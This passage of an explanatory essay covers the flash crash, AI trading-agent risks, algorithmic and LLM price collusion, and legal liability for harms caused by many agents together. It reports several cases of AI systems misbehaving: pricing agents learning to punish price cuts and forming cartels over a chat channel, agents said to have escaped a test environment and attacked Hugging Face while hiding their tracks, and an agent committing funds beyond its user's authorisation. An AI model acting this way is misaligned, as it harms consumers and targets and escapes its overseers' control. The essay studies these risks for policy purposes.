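European law relies less on the trader's state of mind. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, *Market manipulation*, covers any order or other behaviour that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that is likely to keep a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Traders can defend themselves by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. France's highest administrative court took a similar approach to the EU's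 separate rules for energy markets in a 2021 case involving the trading company Vitol. It held that a likely false signal was enough and that the regulator did not have to show manipulative intent, as *Market manipulation prohibition under REMIT* explains.

A rule of this kind would make it easier to penalise someone like Sarao, but it is hard to apply to the rest of the crash. The fund wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, so its orders gave a true signal of supply. If a regulator argued that the orders had produced an artificial price, the fund could reply that it was protecting its investments. The most misleading signal may have been the trading volume, which suggested that there were many buyers. But that volume came from many genuine trades by several firms, and under the European rule each participant's behaviour is still assessed separately.

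### What the conviction could fix

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted that between 2009 and 2014 he placed thousands of orders he did not intend to trade, and that he made at least $12.8 million from the scheme, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors asked for leniency because of his "extraordinary cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

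His sentence could have depended on what he had caused. Aldrich and colleagues point out that federal sentencing guidelines for fraud count only reasonably foreseeable losses, and they argue that the court should therefore not punish him more severely because of the crash.

The case did help the authorities deal with spoofing. Sarao showed investigators how to recognise it, and the government reprogrammed its detection software. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen other people. But none of this stops a large automated order from speeding up when fast traders pass contracts among themselves. Aldrich and colleagues' main worry about such prosecutions is that regulators might treat them as a substitute for repairing the market.

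So a crime took place that day and may have contributed to the crash, but the criminal was not trying to cause it. The crash was not an accident in the narrow sense either, because the fund's program and the high-frequency traders' programs apparently worked as their owners wanted. Critics can still fault the fund for using a program that ignored the price. A price limit might have slowed the selling, much as a price cap would have stopped the booksellers' spiral. But in a market as thin as those in the lower rows of the table, another large seller could have had the same effect.

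### Pauses and price bands

A circuit breaker stops trading after a sharp price movement, so nobody has to decide whether the sellers are frightened, dishonest or following a formula. By the time the joint report appeared, the industry was testing circuit breakers for individual stocks, and regulators had proposed a consolidated audit trail, a shared record to help them reconstruct events. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, thought regulators could do little more to prevent another flash crash.

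Exchanges later replaced the trial with price bands, under a plan called "limit up-limit down". The bands block trades at prices too far from a stock's average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses. A 5% band around Accenture's price of $39.98 would have blocked any sale below about $37.98, so the price could not have dropped to a cent within three minutes.

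The events of 6 May also show why it matters which markets a pause covers. The five-second pause applied only to the futures market, and Accenture's share price collapsed after the pause ended. For several minutes afterwards, orders on Nasdaq for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stopped following E-mini prices in the usual way.

Regulators generally credit the pause in futures trading with ending the fall, but Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. At about 2:42:45, one source of share prices began mixing current trades with old ones, and the delay grew to 90 seconds. The rules allowed this. Traders who noticed the conflicting prices might sensibly have stopped trading until they knew which were current. The recovery began only after this source had also halted briefly, about 15 seconds after futures trading resumed. The pause may therefore have helped mainly by giving the delayed prices time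 to catch up.

Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, because the frantic trading could equally have caused the delays. But it suggests that faster reporting is another remedy, one that doesn't require a culprit. The time limit for reporting these trades fell to 30 seconds in November 2010 and to 10 seconds in 2013.

Pauses and price bands limit how far prices can move before people can react, but they don't prevent programs from triggering each other.

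### Trading agents that behave alike

In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading bots might converge on similar strategies and amplify market movements (Gizmodo, *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*). This could happen even if firms bought their models from different suppliers, since separately developed language models often make the same mistakes.

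According to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, the committee also raised the more sinister possibility that an AI model might learn that its firm makes more money when markets are in turmoil, and then act to make turmoil more likely. The model would then be aiming for a crisis that nobody at the firm had asked for, whereas the first case doesn't require any program to aim for one.

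By April 2026 the Bank was running simulations. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that tests would focus on "herding" that could make selloffs worse, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June she warned that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown". The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) explains that the danger would come from agents all responding the same way to the same signal, not from irrational behaviour.

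Herding was only part of what happened in 2010. The damage came from the combination of the fund's program and the high-frequency traders' programs, which followed very different rules. A simulation that tested only whether agents copy one another could miss such a crash.

The Bank is also researching "kill switches" for trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). Like a circuit breaker, a kill switch could work without proof of intent. But the E-mini market nearly ran out of buyers on 6 May, and switching off agents that were still buying would have made the shortage worse. Whoever controls the switch would need to know within seconds which agents are draining liquidity and which are supplying it.

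## Can pricing software raise prices without anyone agreeing to it?

The booksellers' programs pushed their prices so high that nobody would pay them. Two programs could do more harm by keeping prices slightly above the competitive level for years. This would be collusion, which Hammond and colleagues count as a type of multi-agent failure, but it might happen without any contact between the sellers.

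### Why the law looks for an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each makes 10 cents a litre and sells 400 litres an hour, for a profit of €40 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents, it sells 600 litres an hour and makes €48, until the other matches the cut. After that, each sells 400 litres again but makes only €32. Both open for ten hours a day and return to the old price every morning. A station that cuts its price at opening time, and whose rival matches it after *h* hours, earns

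48 × *h* + 32 × (10 − *h*)

euros that day. This is more than the usual €400 only if *h* is greater than 5. Each owner can read the other's sign and expects a response within minutes, so neither cuts the price.

This is tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. If the owners had agreed by telephone to keep their margins at 10 cents, they would have committed a crime in the United States, where the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". They have broken no law because they made no agreement, although drivers pay the same either way. In *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

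One reason for this leniency is that a remedy is hard to find. Although a court can order two owners to stop telephoning each other, it can't sensibly order one to ignore the other's posted prices. Another reason is that high prices are poor evidence of collusion, since they may reflect high costs.

The law has also been based on the assumption that people find tacit collusion very difficult, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In early laboratory experiments, tacit collusion was common with two human sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more, though some later experiments found more of it. If software is better at it than people are, the law may leave a larger problem unaddressed than it was designed for.

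### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs could learn tacit collusion by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation it might face. Their main experiment had two sellers and 15 possible prices. A situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous period, so there were 225 situations and each program kept 3,375 scores.

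After each period, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best score in the new situation).

The learning rate *α*, here 0.15, determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The factor *δ*, here 0.95, determines how much future profits count relative to current ones. A price cut may bring a good profit now but get a low score if the rival's response reduces the program's later profits.

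The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually relied more on their scores. About half of their choices were still random after 173,000 periods, but only about 2% after a million.

The two products were similar but not identical, and each cost 1 to supply. If both sellers competed normally, they would charge about 1.47 and each earn about 0.22 per period. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn about 0.34 on each. Calvano and colleagues measured how far the programs had moved from competition towards monopoly:

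profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. Over 1,000 runs of the main experiment, the average gain was 0.85, or a profit of about 0.32 for each seller. With other learning rates and amounts of experimentation, the average ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, so adding sellers increased competition but did not fully restore it.

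High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned to collude, because the programs might have been bad at finding the most profitable price. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that had been forced to cut its price ended up worse off than if it had not.

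Prices stayed close to the competitive level when the programs could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, and also when they gave little weight to the future. This is good evidence that punishment kept prices high in the main experiment. Nobody had told the programs to punish price cuts, and they left "no trace whatever of concerted action".

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study the spread of pricing software, which became widely available there in 2017.

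The researchers could not see which stations had bought pricing software, so they looked for stations whose pricing habits had changed abruptly in at least two of four ways within four weeks (Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). For example, a station might start changing its prices more often and responding faster to its rivals. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

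A station might also buy the software because its business was changing for some other reason. To account for this, the team estimated the effect of adoption from how many of the same brand's stations had adopted, since a brand's decision to support the software should not depend on conditions at one station.

Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

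The example of the two stations across the road suggests why adoption by one station isn't enough to raise prices. If only one has the software, its program can match the other's price cuts immediately, but the manager opposite may take more than five hours to respond to a cut. The program can therefore still gain by undercutting her. Once both stations have the software, neither can gain this way. Clark and Ershov report that in markets where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted, as one would expect if the programs had to learn.

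The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern. For markets where every station adopted the software, the estimate was 28% in a 2020 draft by Assad and her co-authors, 38% in the 2021 draft and almost 40% in the 2023 summary. The notice for a 2024 talk, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, gives 30%.

The study also can't show whether rival stations used different programs or the same one. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, notes that many German stations adopted software from a single company, a2i Systems. Competitors that were both its customers may not have been learning independently. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

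### Sellers that use language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran a similar market in which GPT-4 set the price for each of two sellers. In every period, each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. It could leave notes for itself but could not communicate with its rival. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Over 300 periods, prices settled well above the competitive level.

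Fish and colleagues then compared two versions of the instructions. Both told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. One added that it should not take actions that "undermine profitability", while the other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. A shopkeeper might write either without much thought, but the first version led to substantially higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first version also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

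The agents' notes offer a partial explanation, since agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against a price war, its next price rose by an average of about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Concern about price wars can therefore raise prices, but only 221 of more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans expressed it, so it may not explain very much. The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiment. It comes from small correlations between one agent's price and its rival's previous price, which might only mean that the agents followed each other's prices.

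GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2. They also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it said it would not. A cautious merchant could therefore ask the same question, be reassured and still end up charging too much.

Real competitors are less alike than two copies of one model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which differences matter, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profits over a long period, and a "short-sighted" one mainly pursued immediate profit.

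| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
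| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers brought prices down, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Five sellers were enough to restore competition almost completely, though, oddly, prices were higher with three sellers than with two. Fish and colleagues had found that high prices persisted when sellers used different pricing agents, so it remains unclear how much variety among agents protects against high prices.

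In all these experiments, the agents could communicate only through their prices. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports on a simulated auction in which models from every major developer also had an optional chat channel. Their only instruction was to maximise profit, but they repeatedly used the channel to form cartels. One model proposed that all the sellers ask for 63 in the next round. Two managers who exchanged such messages would have made an illegal agreement. Whether the same is true of two programs depends partly on whether software can have intentions of its own.

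### How much the experiments show

One objection to the Q-learning result is that the programs learned too slowly to matter. With a typical setting, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that profits began to rise long before the programs finished learning.

Slow learning is no longer a good reason to dismiss the risk, because newer methods are much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more advanced learning method that could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months at the same pace. The 300 periods in Fish and colleagues' experiment would take 25 hours. Language models don't have to learn about markets from nothing, because their training data includes a great deal of writing about competition.

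A second objection is that firms may not use these programs. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing. This is a fair criticism of the early experiments, but it applies less to language models. Fish and colleagues report that several large airlines, including Delta, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing.

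The results also depend on how the programs are designed. Q-learning programs do not collude if they keep experimenting often enough, according to research cited in the survey. It also matters whether a program learns only from the price it charged or also works out what it would have earned at other prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes work by the economist John Asker and colleagues, who traced high prices to programs that learned only from the price they charged. These programs had no memory of past prices, so they could not have been punishing each other. The high prices came from poor learning, and a better program might have competed harder.

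*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes a recent warning against treating high algorithmic prices and collusion as the same thing. Brown and MacKay show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that software can raise prices even when every seller is competing sensibly. Suppose a shopkeeper sets her prices once a week, while a rival's program undercuts her by 1% within minutes, whatever she charges. Cutting her price wins her no customers, so she may as well keep it high, and the program then stays just below it. The program only has to be faster than she is, without punishing her or cooperating with her. But this can't easily explain the German results, because margins there did not rise when only some of the stations in a market had adopted pricing software.

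Frick's results fall in between. In 36% of his simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where punishments did not support the high prices, a seller could typically have gained only a few hundredths of a percent by cutting its price. A firm would hardly notice missing such a small gain, so high prices could survive without effective punishment.

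The simulated markets are also simple, with a handful of sellers, fixed costs, and buyers who respond to prices in a regular way. Calvano and colleagues found that random changes in demand reduced the profit gain only slightly, from 0.85 to between 0.70 and 0.80, but a competitor entering and leaving at random brought it below 0.60. They did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would make it harder for a rival to tell a justified price cut from an attempt to win its customers. The German study avoids these simplifications by using price records from real petrol stations, but researchers had to infer which stations were using the software. The two kinds of evidence are stronger together than either is alone, but they don't show how common the problem is outside petrol retailing.

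### When competitors share a vendor

Whether the sellers got their prices from the same company matters a great deal legally. If they did, investigators can examine contracts, sales presentations and data transfers, and may find an arrangement between people. Lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when competitors (the spokes) coordinate through an intermediary (the hub).

RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, is the best-known example. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants filed a series of lawsuits against it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers, alleging that the landlords had used the software to collude (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Each landlord had given RealPage private data about its leases. In December 2023, the judge allowed the main claims to proceed, partly because each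 landlord allegedly did this knowing that its competitors were doing the same and that RealPage would use everyone's data to recommend rents. Sharing private data with that knowledge is much closer to an agreement than reading a rival's posted prices.

In October 2026 the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. They involve 41 companies, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* (2026). A settlement avoids a trial, so the case did not establish whether the landlords had conspired.

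The Justice Department brought its own case against RealPage in 2024. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop its software from using competitors' current private data to set rents, and to train its models only on private data at least a year old. The landlord Willow Bridge also settled with the department (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). Several states have argued that RealPage's settlement does not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In a separate case brought by the District of Columbia, a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

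Keppo and colleagues see their experiment as support for the theory behind the Justice Department's case, because prices fell when one agent had less data. But the settlement takes private data away from all RealPage's customers equally, whereas the experiment tested what happens when only one seller loses access.

Competitors don't violate antitrust law just by using the same pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotel operators that had licensed the same software. The guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and argued instead that the licences themselves restrained trade. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected that argument, reasoning that buying the same tool as a competitor does not restrict anyone's freedom to compete. The hotels remained free to ignore the recommended prices,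 and the guests did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

Two states have since made such cases easier to bring. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting its recommended price. Plaintiffs no longer have to begin by describing facts that tend to rule out independent decisions, which is difficult before they have seen the companies' internal documents. But except under the coercion rule, they still have to prove an agreement to win.

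New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, goes further but covers only housing. It prohibits landlords from "knowingly or with reckless disregard" setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from two or more owners or managers. Liability doesn't require proof that the landlords communicated with one another. The law extends to recklessness, the third rung of the fault ladder, so a landlord who strongly suspected that his software used other landlords' private data and decided not to ask could be liable even if he never wanted to fix rents. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech.

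European law is broader, prohibiting "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In 1972 the EU's Court of Justice defined these as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged the agencies using it about a limit on discounts, then built the limit into the system. The Court held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. So silence can be enough if someone sent a message and the firms knew about it.

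### When each seller has its own program

Now suppose the two petrol stations buy software from different companies. The programs use only public prices, and after a year each has learned that the other will match any cut. Both stations' margins rise by a third. An investigator would find no shared vendor, no exchange of private data and no messages between the stations.

None of these laws clearly covers this case. The stations have made no agreement, so the Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies does not apply. California's law applies only to common algorithms. New York's does not cover petrol, and it applies only to software that combines data from several landlords. European courts have long allowed firms to adapt "intelligently" to what their competitors do, as long as the firms have no contact with each other. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most countries a firm does not break competition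 law by adopting pricing software on its own initiative.

The owners may not have intended any of this, since each only asked for higher profits. They might notice the wider margins, guess the reason and be pleased. But a human manager who stopped cutting prices because her rival always matched the cuts would not be breaking the law either.

Some economists therefore suggest regulating the pricing rule instead of looking for communication. A program can be examined, unlike a rule that people colluding tacitly keep in their heads. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a copy of the program and repeat the forced price cut in a simulation of the industry to see whether the program punishes it. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, has suggested that if the evidence of harm grows, firms in cases of prohibited conduct might have to prove that their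 algorithms did not contribute to it.

A rule against punishing a competitor's price cuts would be difficult to write, because matching a lower price is usually good for customers. A ban might protect high prices by discouraging the cuts it was meant to encourage. With language models, a regulator would also have to decide which instructions to prohibit, when even a phrase as innocent as "undermine profitability" can change how the agents behave. Telling the agents not to collude may help, since Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions, but in Huang and colleagues' simulations, instructions to be fair often failed.

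A test could also miss collusion that depends on a particular rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired their trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again as the programs adapted. An authority that briefly tested one station's program against a standard opponent might therefore see almost normal competition. To detect the collusion, it would have to obtain both stations' programs and run them together, even if it suspected neither owner of wrongdoing.

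## Who is liable when no one had the required intent?

Competition law gives drivers little help when two petrol stations' programs separately learn to keep prices high, because the owners never agreed to anything. Most other branches of law don't require an agreement, but they usually require fault and a causal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Both can be missing when agents cause harm together.

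In the clinic example, the booking service failed when ten patients' AI agents queried it at nine o'clock. Suppose the clinic is in the United States and each agent came from a different developer. The outage cost the clinic $2,000. It also harmed a man who phoned that morning about an infected hand, couldn't get an appointment and spent the next week in hospital. The clinic wants its money back, the man wants compensation, and a prosecutor is considering whether anyone committed a crime.

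### Down the fault ladder

The prosecutor would probably start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Its definition of damage includes making a system unavailable, so an outage counts even if all the data survives. The Act contains three offences of causing damage.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Where the case fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a program or command that damages a computer | The defendant intended the damage | Every patient wanted the service to work |
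| Breaking into a computer and recklessly damaging it | He deliberately gained access without permission, and was reckless about the damage | The clinic invites patients to use the service |
| Breaking into a computer and causing damage and loss | He deliberately gained access without permission; his state of mind about the damage doesn't matter | The clinic invites patients to use the service |

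When someone organises the activity that causes harm, their intent can make them liable. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union in dispute with a home builder urged its members to call and email the company, and hired a firm to place automated calls. The messages clogged the company's voicemail and email. A federal appeals court let the company sue for intentional damage because it had alleged that the union meant to disrupt its business. The court rejected a claim of unauthorised access because anyone may call or email a company. Ten agents each trying to book an appointment can block a service just as thoroughly without anyone organising them.

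Intent is hard to prove even when AI agents plainly break in. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, trying to steal data and covering their tracks, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws may be of limited use in such cases because legislators wrote the intent requirements for human perpetrators (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Gabriel Weil, another law professor, fears a wider gap, in which an agent might do what would be a crime if a person did it and current law might hold nobody responsible, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

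A different statute might require only knowledge. If each agent queries at nine with a probability of 0.9, the service fails almost every morning, and after a few weeks the patients may be practically certain that it will. But each patient, like the skipper in the overfished sea, can say that his own agent's query hardly ever determines whether the service fails.

Recklessness requires a substantial risk, which is, oddly, easier to show at a clinic with fewer outages. If each query is sent with probability 0.5, a given query has about a 25% chance of determining whether an outage occurs. But the risk must also be unjustifiable, and wanting to see a doctor is a good reason to send a query.

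In 1947, Judge Learned Hand suggested that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose the precaution is to wait a random few minutes before querying, which costs a patient $30 because he may lose the appointment he wanted.

| | Each agent queries with probability 0.5 | Each agent queries with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one query makes the difference | 24.6% | 0.7% |
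| Average damage from that query, at $2,000 an outage | $492 | $15 |
| Cost of the precaution | $30 | $30 |
| Careless by Hand's formula? | Yes | No |

At the busier clinic, no patient is negligent under Hand's test. Yet together the ten patients could have prevented an almost certain $2,000 loss by giving up a total of $300. Judges seldom work with figures like these, and real patients wouldn't know the service's limit, so they would be even harder to blame. Courts also usually refuse to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses like the clinic's.

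Negligence is easier to establish against someone who could see more than the patients did. Network engineers have long known that machines transmitting at the same instant can jam a shared line, and they prevent this by making each machine wait a random interval. If one developer had supplied all ten agents, leaving out such a delay would look careless. With ten developers, each can make the same excuse as the patients. Negligence is easiest to establish against the clinic, which could have discovered the limit of five and chose to release every appointment at nine, so the injured man's best claim may be against it. If the clinic sued the patients, they could reply that a simple queue would have prevented the harm.

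Under strict product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still show that the product was defective. American law recognises defects of manufacture, design and warning, as Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. The agents have no manufacturing defect, because each works as its developer designed it. A design claim is more promising, because courts commonly consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and adding a random delay is an obvious alternative. But each developer can answer that a delay in its own agent alone would have changed nothing that morning.

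### When nine others would have done it anyway

That answer follows from the but-for test. No single query made the difference, so none of the ten owners is liable. With only six queries, as in the outage that did not meet Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk, every query would have been a cause. Adding four contributors therefore relieves everyone of responsibility, which can't be right.

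Courts faced this problem long before computers. In *Anderson* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine in Minnesota merged with other fires and burned a man's property. Under the but-for test, the railway could have argued that the other fires would have burned the property anyway, but the court held it liable if its own fire was a material part of the cause. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, now treats each of several acts as a cause if each alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

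No query was enough alone, since it took six to bring down the service, but the *Restatement*'s commentary covers this too. In its example, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls over. One person's weight wouldn't have moved the car, but any two people's would have, so each of the three counts as a cause. At the clinic, the ten agents can form 210 groups of six, each just large enough to crash the service. Every agent belongs to 126 of these groups, which would be too small without it. A court that followed the commentary would treat all ten queries as causes, even though the agents had different owners, as long as the clinic's logs showed whose they were.

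This is the most useful of the repairs, but it only covers people who were careless, as the three people leaning on the car were. The doctrine stops a careless person from pleading that his act made no difference. The patients can still argue that they weren't careless in the first place, because each patient's act made no difference. At the busier clinic, they passed Hand's test for that reason.

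Pollution law offers a way around this. In *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881), a Maryland court held that a butcher who drained blood into a stream could not defend himself by pointing out that many others also polluted it. The standard American textbook on torts, by Prosser and Keeton, suggests judging each polluter's conduct in light of what the others are doing. Applied to AI agents, this would mean that a query that is reasonable when traffic is light may be unreasonable once the agent's owner knows that nine others are coming. The court would still have to decide how much each owner knew.

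Criminal liability is harder to prove when several causes combine. In *Burrage* (2014), a man died after taking heroin along with several other drugs. The US Supreme Court refused to hold the dealer responsible for the death under a federal sentencing law, because prosecutors had not shown that the man would have lived without the heroin, or that the heroin alone would have killed him.

Joint and several liability applies once a court has decided that several people are responsible for one indivisible injury. The claimant can collect everything from any one of them, who may then try to recover the others' shares. This would help the injured man if some of the agents' owners were bankrupt or untraceable. It would work reasonably well for companies, which can insure themselves, but one patient with savings might have to pay the whole hospital bill because of a single query. Many American states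 have limited the doctrine because it can be so hard on minor contributors.

Market-share liability comes from a California case, *Sindell* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy developed cancer years later and could not tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made their mothers' pills. The court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market, unless that manufacturer could prove it had not made the pills.

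The clinic's logs, by contrast, identify all ten contributors, but dividing the bill by share could still be useful. If one developer's agents sent seven queries and another's sent three, they could pay 70% and 30%. Museums that can't identify the bots overloading their websites are more like the women in *Sindell*. However, courts have mostly confined the doctrine to DES, partly because few other products are so interchangeable. Copies of one AI model may be about as interchangeable as pills, but then the claimant already knows who developed the model.

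The law also requires a proximate cause, which roughly means the harm must be a foreseeable kind of result. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that a failure spreading through well-behaved agents has no proximate cause of the kind tort law needs. They add that when collusion emerges between agents, there is no intent to attribute to anyone, and that some attacks combine systems that all work within their specifications, so there is no defective component to sue over.

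They link each of these gaps to a different type of harm, but the clinic's outage nearly has all three. Two of the gaps seem narrower than they suggest. After a few Monday crashes, another is foreseeable, even if nobody can foresee which agents will be involved. And a claimant can argue that the specification is the defect. Their more practical worry is evidence. Each owner controls and sees only part of what happened, and some harms appear only in statistics about a whole population, so no individual can prove a claim.

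### Replacing intent with something easier to prove

In their 2024 article *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold AI agents to objective standards. They reason that if liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, people might avoid liability by using such programs. A court might presume that an agent intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, or require reasonable care whatever anyone intended. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the agent would be responsible if it failed to meet the standard.

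An objective standard would help with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whose conduct would be unlawful if a person did it. It would help less at the clinic, because an agent that politely requests one appointment meets any ordinary standard of care, so its owner has no failure to answer for. In some areas, intent also lets courts draw useful distinctions that an objective standard would lose, such as between a spoofer and a trader who honestly changes his mind.

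If a company's employee injures somebody at work, the company usually has to pay, which lawyers call vicarious liability. It can also be liable for choosing or supervising the employee carelessly. Gabison and Xian apply these rules to AI agents and suggest that when an agent recruits other agents for parts of a task, the person who deployed it could be liable for negligent supervision. They also discuss the case for putting liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, often the company providing the agent, because users can rarely find or fix its faults.

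*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the usual ways of controlling an employee, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may not work well on agents that act very quickly, on a huge scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. At the clinic, there is a more basic objection to holding the patients liable. Each patient chose a sensible agent and would have approved its every step, and an owner can't be vicariously liable for a wrong that the agent didn't commit. The clinic could have avoided the harm most cheaply, but it had no agent.

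*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) focuses on the relationship between a user and an agent. In one of its cases, a man asked his AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship while he slept. Yao proposes that the court read the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

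The framework then borrows existing doctrines according to what the log shows:

- If the person controlled every step, the AI was a tool, and the ordinary rules on defective products apply.
- If the person and the AI planned together, as in the Davos case, courts can draw on the rules for contractors and professional advisers.
- If the AI drifted away from the task by itself, courts can treat it like an employee who wandered off on business of his own, and turn to strict product liability.

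Yao also proposes requiring developers to build agents that check their constraints, are open about what they don't know, confirm important steps and keep good logs. This is practical, and a confirmation step would probably have prevented the sponsorship. But each of the four cases in the paper concerns one AI system and its user. All ten logs from the clinic would show an agent doing only what its user had authorised.

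Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, already prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence, but the ten patients wouldn't need that defence.

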